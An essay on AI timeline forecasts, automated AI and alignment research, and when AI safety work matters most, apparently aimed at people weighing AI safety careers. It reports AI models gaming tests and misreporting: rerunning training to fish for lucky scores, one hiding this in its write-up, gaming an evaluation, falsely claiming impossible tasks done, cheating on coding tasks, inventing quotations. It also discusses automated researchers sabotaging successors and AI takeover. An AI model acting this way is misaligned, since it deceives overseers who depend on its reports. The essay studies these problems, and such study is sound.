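Most forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, because forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for a decisive choice, such as an agreement to slow AI development. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told the 80,000 Hours podcaster Tom Reed that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow frontier AI if they agreed to. Nobody can predict with much confidence whether or when such a small group will agree.

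### The forecasts and their definitions

Current forecasts run from 2027 to the late 2030s, partly because they refer to different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the shortest forecast and comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic in a podcast interview for the organisation. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave the longest forecast when he spoke to Robert Wiblin on 2 July.

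| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Jack Clark | Automated AI research | 60% by the end of 2028 |
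| Geoffrey Irving | Full superintelligence | Two to three years from June 2026, though 10–20 is possible |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI: able to take over the world if it wanted to, and making science and technology advance at least twice as fast | Median 2038 |

The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher compares AI working without people to people working without AI. A company could prefer the AI and still get better results by keeping some of its researchers, so human research could still matter after AI reaches this level. Ord's event, which he calls "the deadline for alignment", is closer to a real deadline. It also requires enough computing power to run AI at a scale that changes the world. Someone could therefore consistently expect automated AI research in 2030 and transformative AI several years later.

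Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a reader thinks the 2027 forecast has a 70% chance of being right without a slowdown, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, their overall estimate would be 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

### Why the shortest forecast moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they raised to 75% in July. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected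 the fastest progress of anyone in the group, then saw a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Three months later, everyone in the group thought one was likely in 2027.

The biggest reason for the change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

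Lifland and colleagues turned this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The number can be reproduced by counting 80% of a doubling multiplicatively, which gives 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the factor of two. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. With 1.4 instead of two, the calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.3. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

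Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, and most of them pointed to 2027:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending a chart of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

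The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, since much of the data comes from one company over a short period. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, most of the estimates are too early. It still seems right to take 2027 seriously, because a group that had recently reported slower progress than it expected moved its forecast sharply earlier when it saw new evidence, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

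### Ord's case for a later date

Ord doesn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He objects to treating a short forecast as certain, and he has two main reasons for expecting a longer wait.

Nobody knows what kind of progress is still needed. If advanced AI requires only many small improvements to existing methods, AI may soon be able to make them, and growth could be explosive. If it requires rare new ideas like those that first produced neural networks, models had not yet shown that they could come up with them. Ord makes the same point about mathematics. AI could prove statements in an existing theory, but it had not invented a theory, as Claude Shannon did when he made it possible to ask how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord said this before AI's larger results of the autumn, which weaken any argument that AI can't handle deep problems. But in proving a 167-year-old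 conjecture, AI was still answering a question that a person had already posed.

His other reason is that intelligence isn't the same as experience. A system that became superintelligent inside a data centre would be like a very bright graduate who has never held a job. Ord guesses that it would take between six months and 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the role. This is plausible for running a large company, where much of the knowledge comes from living through events. It is a weaker argument for AI research, because most of that work happens on computers and AI companies can give their models a record of every past experiment. So inexperience would mainly delay AI's effect on the world, and might leave several years between when AI outperforms alignment researchers and when the decisive choices are over.

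### What happens when AI does the research

Tests of AI working alone on whole projects show a large gap between its engineering and its judgement. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and full access to the web. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

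They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the research team, because nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but they tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their money unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection.

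Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training, giving each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. It scored their methods against a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable's achieved no real improvement.

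Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. A person would have to check everything such a researcher produced, which would remove much of the benefit.

Newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they had probably seen the human paper in training. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. The models therefore struggled to carry out a known idea as well as to think of one, which is somewhat at odds with the engineering success that Kirgis and colleagues saw. The results probably differ because Epoch required a method that worked, while the agents in the other test could finish all their experiments and report that nothing had worked.

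These results will soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that progress is becoming harder to measure. However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two strongest in Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

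AI can fail at whole projects and still double the pace of a leading company if people choose the projects and AI does much of the labour, as happens at Anthropic. In a similar example from OpenAI, a researcher wrote a loosely worded prompt, and GPT-5.6 Sol then carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's claim that this saved its researchers several weeks. So the tests don't refute the METR estimate. They do show how much has to change before a company could do without its researchers, and the AI Futures Project expects that change in about a year.

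### Laboratories' tests on alignment problems

The most relevant tests for someone considering alignment research are those in which AI does that research. AI has done very well on these, at least when results are compared by a numerical score.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising superhuman AI. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel with a shared forum, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished when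 the agents' method was tried in production.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a later experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train away known faults such as deception and flattery. The experimenters compared them with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After about six hours, the agents were on average beating the best human ideas. The experiment also suggests that the agents might not need guidance from experienced people.

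This comparison strongly favours the agents, because the humans each submitted one idea without seeing its score, while the agents could see their scores and try again. It still shows that a person shouldn't plan a career around improving scores on known alignment faults, because AI already does that cheaply. It provides much less evidence about faults nobody has yet described. *Anthropic's Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

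### From checkable proofs to research that is hard to judge

AI has succeeded in mathematics partly because proofs are easy to check by computer. A model can produce thousands of attempts at a proof, and a program such as Lean will reject the wrong ones. Developers can also use the results to train the next model. In alignment, researchers may find that a method for making AI honest works on today's models, but no program can check whether it will work on a system cleverer than its supervisors.

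Mistakes in alignment research can also do more harm. Irving points out that if an attempt to make AI more capable fails, developers see a weak model and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. In the paper on alignment failures, Bowkis and colleagues add that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people misjudge the work and miss errors. The reruns in Epoch's test are a mild example, which Epoch caught because it had the transcripts and a score to check against.

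There are also good reasons to expect the skill to carry over. Irving thinks people put too much weight on the gap between checkable and "fuzzy" tasks, although he considers it the largest uncertainty in his own forecast. Some alignment research can also become checkable. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, works on mathematical theories of alignment, and he expects AI to be unusually good at this because it can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. For mathematicians hoping to move into AI safety, the work closest to their training may therefore be among the first that AI takes over.

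AI might also learn to judge research. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewer that the agents consulted never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If it can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train models, much as they use Lean. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer might reject everything. Someone could test this fairly easily by giving it a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers. The result would be more informative about how long human research will matter than another solved conjecture.

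### Three scenarios, and the last 1% of the work

Todd finds it useful to plan around three scenarios. In the first, people at the leading companies are right that they will automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows, perhaps in 2030 or as early as 2028. In the second, they are broadly right but too optimistic about bottlenecks such as the supply of computing power, so automated AI research arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, the current approach stops producing gains, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades. Todd leaves readers to judge how likely each scenario is. He recalls that in February some of the forecasters with the best records gave a 10% chance of automated AI research within the year.

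The amount of work AI leaves for people matters, as well as the timing. Todd describes an economic model by Epoch AI in which AI goes from doing 10% of tasks in 2026 to all of them by around 2030 or 2032. Human wages rise tenfold, keep rising for a few years while companies adopt the technology, and then crash. If AI stops at 99% of tasks, wages never crash, because everyone moves into the remaining 1%, which becomes extremely valuable.

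The same arithmetic applies to research. If a project takes a person 100 hours and AI does 90 of those hours' work almost instantly, the person can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. If AI does 99 hours' worth, the person can finish 100. Once AI does the last hour's work as well, the person adds nothing.

| Share of the work AI does | Projects a person can finish in 100 hours |
| --- | --- |
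| 0% | 1 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | The person is no longer needed |

Real projects would speed up less, because experiments take time and computing power no matter how fast the thinking is. The example also assumes that there are 100 projects worth doing. That assumption seems more plausible for AI safety than for accounting, where Todd remarks that most people need their accounts done only once a year. But even if the remaining human work is very valuable, there may not be many people doing it. A company might need five people to make the final judgements for ten thousand AI agents, and a newcomer would have to be better at this than the people already there.

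Todd's example of bank tellers suggests how this might go. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a branch needed, but banks opened more branches because each was cheaper to run, and the number of tellers rose for another 20 years. It then fell a lot when customers started to bank on their phones and stopped visiting branches. Software engineers may be in the first phase now. Todd says they feel busier because agents write more code than anyone has time to review.

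### Will research taste be the last human contribution?

Many researchers expect research taste to be the last thing people contribute. Ord's view of mathematics supports this. There are infinitely many true statements, so someone has to decide which ones are interesting. Mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, and when machines took that over, they moved on to other work. Ord thinks automating proofs might similarly free them to ask questions and invent theories, though he doesn't claim that AI will never do those things too.

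The evidence from agents fits this so far. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. The paper concludes that such agents most need to improve at forming questions that matter. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents started with reasonable ideas but were bad at telling whether an idea had failed or had only been poorly tested. Experienced researchers learn to tell the difference partly from having given up on good ideas too early.

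Even if research taste is the last ability AI acquires, humans may not keep their advantage in it for long. Lifland and colleagues treat taste as another ability that improves with time, and they extrapolate it to get their dates of July or September 2027. In the median run of their full model, AI's taste had already reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026. They inferred this from how fast Anthropic seems to be moving rather than measuring it, and it is hard to reconcile with agents giving up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. But those agents used models from the summer, and Anthropic has stronger ones that outsiders can't test.

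People may be needed to check research for longer than they are needed to choose its direction. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the validation of AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. AI can quickly suggest a thousand research directions, and if a few are excellent, the scarce skill is recognising them and noticing when a result is too good to be true. People may also keep some decisions simply because they refuse to hand them over, such as whether to deploy a system that might be dangerous. However, very few people make that decision, and it depends more on authority than on research taste.

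### Turning a forecast into an annual closing chance

To compare plans of different lengths, it helps to convert a forecast into an annual closing chance, the probability that the window closes in a given year if it is still open when the year begins. Take Clark's 60% by the end of 2028, and assume for now that automated AI research closes the window. Counting from the start of 2027, the window has a 40% chance of staying open for two years. If the closing chance *c* is the same each year, then (1 − *c*)² = 0.4, so 1 − *c* = 0.63 and *c* is about 37%. In general, a probability *P* of closing within *n* years gives

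*c* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

The table's middle forecast, even odds by the end of 2032, illustrates Todd's second scenario. Its long forecast is Ord's median of 2038, treated as the end of that year.

| Forecast | Annual closing chance | Still open at end of 2028 | Still open at end of 2031 | Still open at end of 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short: 60% by end of 2028 | 37% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
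| Middle: 50% by end of 2032 | 11% | 79% | 56% | 31% |
| Long: 50% by end of 2038 | 6% | 89% | 75% | 56% |

The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic than the first row. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028 if nobody slows development, which amounts to a closing chance for 2027 alone. At the other extreme, a plateau with a 50% chance of lasting 30 years implies a closing chance of 2.3% a year.

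The table uses a constant closing chance, which is a simplification. 80,000 Hours expects growth in computing power and research staff to hit bottlenecks around 2028–32, so that AI progress either leads to AGI by roughly then or slows significantly. On that view, the closing chance is higher than in the table for the next few years and lower afterwards.

The table leaves out both complications discussed above. If there is an independent 5% chance each year that decisive choices close the window first, the middle forecast rises from 11% to about 15%. If there is only a 50% chance that automating AI research would end useful human work, the short forecast falls from 37% to about 18%. These adjustments are guesses, but they are large enough to be worth making explicit before debating whether Clark or Ord has the better date.

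Someone who can't choose between the three rows can average them. With equal weight on each, the chance that the window closes in 2027 is 18%. If the window is still open at the start of 2029, the short forecast deserves less weight, and the chance for that year falls to 14%. If it is still open at the start of 2032, the chance for that year is 10%.

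## Whether work done now counts for more than work done later

Comparing a year of AI safety work in 2027 with a year in 2030 requires both the annual chance that the window closes and an estimate of *leverage*, which is how much a fixed amount of good work changes the outcome at a given time. On the middle forecast, the window has a 70% chance of still being open at the start of 2030. A year of work in 2030 is then worth 70% of a year in 2027 if leverage is equal, and seven times as much if leverage is ten times higher. Tenfold leverage would favour 2030 even on the short forecast, where the chance of the window still being open is only 25%.

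Someone who works on AI safety in 2027 can usually still do so in 2030, so few people have to choose between the two years. But they do have to decide what to do in 2027, and some kinds of work lose far more value than others when done early.

### Ord's five effects

Ord addressed this question in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Surveys at the time put the chance of roughly human-level AI at 50% by 2040 or 2050, so Ord was planning for a threat 25 to 35 years away.

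The main reason to wait is what Ord calls *nearsightedness*. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making one sort of AI safer may find that companies build another sort, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Something like this has happened since. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that as late as 2019, leading researchers debated whether anyone could get AI to understand human values, because the dominant approach was to let systems learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. Companies then began to train models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models gained a fair grasp of human values. Anyone who had spent the previous five years teaching values to game-playing systems probably lost much of the benefit of that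 work.

The other four effects favour early work. *Course setting* means changing the direction of a whole effort. If a field is training hundreds of specialists in the wrong subject, someone who notices in the first year prevents more waste than someone who notices in the tenth. *Self-improvement* means lastingly increasing what a person or organisation can do, for example by earning a degree. The gain is useful for longer if it comes sooner.

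*Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred later hours of work. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. The last effect, *serial depth*, arises when each stage of a job has to finish before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about this effect, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

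Ord concluded that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He recommended a decade weighted towards recruiting, organising and choosing priorities, with more of the technical research coming later. Twelve years later, a forum revived the essay and asked readers whether people had spent the decade well. One replied that the community was still short of talent and influence, and had repeatedly pulled people away from the activities that made it grow.

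Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon weaken Ord's case for delaying research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of effective altruism, the movement that much of AI safety came from, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a movement grows by a factor of 17 to 800 over 30 years, but only 1.3 to 2 over three years. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because people can study systems that may be direct ancestors of the dangerous ones. So by Ord's own reasoning, someone who expects AGI within a few years should mostly do direct work, while someone who expects it in the 2050s is still in roughly the same position as Ord was in 2014.

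### Fewer people will be ready for an early arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord with an argument from neglectedness. If AI arrives early, only people already working on safety can have prepared for it, whereas many others will have time to prepare if it arrives late.

The model behind this assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so going from 100 person-years to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of one extra person-year is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work that people will have done by the time they need the answer. To compare work aimed at AI arriving soon (S) with work aimed at AI arriving later (L), Cotton-Barratt multiplied three ratios:

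*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

Here *v* is the value of an extra unit of work, *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant present work is to it, and *r* is the total work it will receive. A few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, and their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work aimed at an early arrival therefore came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one, even though they thought an early arrival less than a quarter as likely. This result is sensitive to the last ratio, for which guesses ran from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 would reverse the answer. A second model, in which today's work attracts more work, made the late scenario about one and a half times as valuable.

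The same method works with current numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the window closes after two years and a 70% chance that it closes after ten, and that a field of 1,000 people grows by 25% a year. The field would do about 2,250 person-years of work in the short scenario and 33,000 in the long one. An extra person-year would count for about 15 times as much in the short scenario, or about six times as much after weighting by the probabilities. So a person can reasonably plan direct research around the short scenario even if they think it is unlikely.

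Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a factor that Cotton-Barratt left out, which is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Its two forecasters estimate that this future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a sudden breakthrough makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. They admit their ranking might have been different on another day. By their estimate, someone should focus on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in that scenario. They find this plausible for people who already know the field and can start direct work immediately, but less so for funders. A mathematician who would need a year to become useful can't start immediately, and would have little time left before the end of 2027.

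Ord returned to the subject this year in *Broad timelines*, where he estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so a book keeps 80% of its value. He accepts that the neglectedness of direct work can matter more than this 20% loss, but still guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time. That guess depends on his long forecast. A five-year project keeps 56% of its value on the middle forecast and 10% on the short one. One commenter, who gave even odds of fully automated AI research within five years, replied that work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives sooner.

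### Choosing projects while the tools improve

In an August 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, gave himself two to five years to contribute intellectually to the world. His main rule was that a project should take less time than AI takes to improve substantially, since otherwise it is better to wait and do the work faster with a newer model. He also advised against working on problems that larger models will solve without anyone's help before the researcher finishes. He regretted that this advice discourages slow, open-ended exploration.

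The rule is right about projects that tie a researcher to old tools, but too strict for most others. Suppose AI tools double a researcher's speed every year, and a project would take three years with today's tools. Someone who starts now and never changes tools finishes in three years, while someone who waits a year and starts with the better tools finishes two and a half years from now. But most researchers can switch tools as they go. If they do, they finish in 1.6 years by starting now, or 2.0 years from now by starting a year later. The extra year of work brings the finish forward by only about five months.

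Sohl-Dickstein also told his audience that they had immense leverage over AI, because small choices early in exponential growth have huge consequences. His examples include the standard that made email open to everyone, the introduction of rabbits to Australia, and the choice of lead as a petrol additive. People remember these choices because they turned out to matter, so they don't show how often early choices do. They do show that some decisions become very hard to undo once millions of people depend on them. He liked safety research for its "huge importance to field size ratio", and thought that researchers often still didn't know the right questions to ask.

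### When AI does a thousand times as much

These arguments all count only human work. AI companies plan to hand much of alignment research to AI, and *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* points out that if they succeed, a lot of today's alignment work would become obsolete. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that people want to automate this research because making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

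Suppose 1,000 researchers work on AI safety for one more year, and AI then does 1,000 times as much work in a single year. The researchers contribute 1,000 person-years and AI contributes the equivalent of 1,000,000, for a total of 1,001,000. One person's year is about a millionth of that total, compared with a thousandth if there were no AI. If none of the researchers had worked that year, the total would have been only 0.1% smaller.

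| AI's effort, as a multiple of the field's yearly effort | One person's share of the total |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 times | 1 in 11,000 |
| 100 times | 1 in 101,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1,001,000 |

Cost alone might not rule out the scenario in the last row. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine copies of Claude beat two human researchers, and each copy cost $22 an hour to run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. At $22 an hour and 2,000 hours to a person-year, a million person-years would cost $44 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. The same team had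 an AI researcher train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model came close to the released model's scores on ten alignment failures.

But an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's only if it produces equally useful research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the automated year produces nothing of value, because nobody catches errors in the results, because companies use their AI for other things, or because the important decisions have already been made. One person's expected share is then 0.1 × 1/1,000 + 0.9 × 1/1,001,000, or about 1 in 10,000. This is about 100 times the earlier figure, and 99% of it comes from the case in which automation fails. So the swamping objection defeats most reasons for doing ordinary alignment research now, but it leaves a strong reason to do work that would help if automation failed or would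 make failure less likely.

### Work that later AI cannot replace

Four kinds of work keep their value: work needed before automated research arrives, work that steers or checks that research, work whose steps must be done in order, and work on irreversible decisions.

The need for work before automation is clearest in the companies' own plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which the first automated researcher helps show that its successor is safe, the successor does the same for the next system, and so on. If the first one secretly pursues its own goals, it can sabotage everything after it, so people have to rule that out before they hand the work over.

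The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that an "AI scientist" will not solve safety for us. One of his two reasons is that there will be no gap between when AI can do expert research and when companies deploy it widely. Abilities improve unevenly, and many competitors release products as soon as they are useful, so by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will already be running things that can cause great harm. Events so far support him, since companies have deployed agents at scale while agents still fail at whole research projects in tests.

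Barak's other reason is that safety, like computer security, needs many layers of protection rather than one brilliant insight, and people must build some of those layers in advance. Finding a software flaw helps little if there is no way to send users a trustworthy update. Even a known fix can take decades to spread. Researchers knew about weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying files, in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020. This reason is weaker than his first because AI could write much of the infrastructure too. Irving is also working on mathematical theories of alignment, betting that insight can do more than Barak thinks. Barak agrees that AI should help with safety research, but he wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to go to safety at all times, so that nobody counts on a burst of safety work at the end.

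Steering can have a large effect because the amount of AI research to be steered is so large. A person who improves the direction of just 0.1% of a million person-years of that research would affect 1,000 person-years, as much work as the whole human field does in a year. This is Ord's course setting on a far larger scale. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be useful, because people can prompt a later AI to continue it instead of relying as much on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

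The experiments only partly support this. In the study of alignment failures, 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues found that starting each agent in a different place helped a great deal, because otherwise the agents all settled on similar ideas. However, the starting points were deliberately vague, and Anthropic reports that detailed instructions made the results worse. If steering takes one sentence per agent, few people need to devote their careers to it.

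Checking automated researchers' work looks like a better use of a career. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. On the mathematics task, one of their agents found that the most common answer was usually right and had the model choose it, which made the experiment pointless. Anthropic disqualified such entries and recommends that people inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

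Inspection may not be enough for harder research. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, worry that a safety assessment could look convincing but be wrong, even if no AI intends to deceive anyone. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, and AI systems that share training data will make similar mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on a test that the system has learned to recognise, that chance could be nearly 10%. Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5.5 claims to have finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time.

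*Serial work* is work whose steps must follow one another, so adding people does not shorten it much. The need for such work is a weaker reason to start now than it first appears, because AI can think faster as well as run in more copies. Suppose a theory needs five steps, each of which takes a person a year. A thousand people still need about five years, but one AI that thinks 20 times faster needs three months. If half of each step is spent waiting for a legislature, a factory or a clinical trial, the AI needs about 2.6 years. The case for starting now is therefore stronger for institutions, treaties and slow experiments than for pure theory. Barak mentions that airlines took 50 years to cut their death rate about a hundredfold.

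Some decisions will be final before better advice arrives. A company might deploy a system that people can't switch off, or a government might give up its power to halt a dangerous training run. Irving told Reed that governments should prepare several responses, including defences against biological and cyber attacks, a pause of a few months just before a dangerous model, and a longer international slowdown. A pause requires officials who understand the problem and rules that let them act, and both must be in place beforehand. Forethought adds that people concerned about safety probably have more influence over leading AI projects now than they will later, because many of them work at or with the leading companies, and governments or Chinese developers may take over the lead. But few newcomers will be close to such decisions, so this reason carries much less weight for anyone without a realistic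 way to affect one.

### Is alignment nearly solved?

If alignment is already going well, more work on it may add little, whether humans or AI do it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit an AI safety job in December 2025 and told Transformer that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

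Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default* that models learn what people consider good and bad from human writing, and that further training has mostly made them better at doing what developers intend. When they misbehave, they are often guessing at what someone wants. In one experiment, a trading agent made an illegal trade after colleagues hinted at it, but clear instructions pushed the rate of such behaviour close to 0% or 100%. In another, training against a lie detector cut lying from 25% to 5%. He also thinks developers can fail many times and still succeed, because models improve gradually and each aligned model can help to supervise the next.

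Several commenters had seen worse behaviour. One reported that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when it was instructed to say if a task was impossible. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it invented ones that were just what he had hoped to find. Others called this ordinary error, and Garriga-Alonso accepted the reports as slight evidence against his view. Even if it is ordinary error, a model that invents convincing evidence is poorly suited to doing alignment research unsupervised.

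He also sees work left to do in AI safety. He would move on to problems such as bioterrorism, permanent dictatorship and the welfare of digital minds, and the first two are part of AI safety as defined here. Dalrymple's new estimate likewise weakens the case for alignment work without removing it. A project that eliminates 1% of the risk lowers the chance of extinction by 0.45 percentage points if the risk is 45%, but by 0.065 points if the risk is 6.5%, so it loses about six-sevenths of its value. Transformer notes that even a 5% risk exceeds some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

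Dalrymple's optimism has not become the general view. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that leading AI researchers still put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Transformer's main reply to the optimists is that the hardest part has not begun. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman. AI has since surpassed people at proving theorems, but proofs are unusually easy to check. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies won't build it without regulation. If he is right, policy work is more urgent even if the technical problem turns out to be easy.

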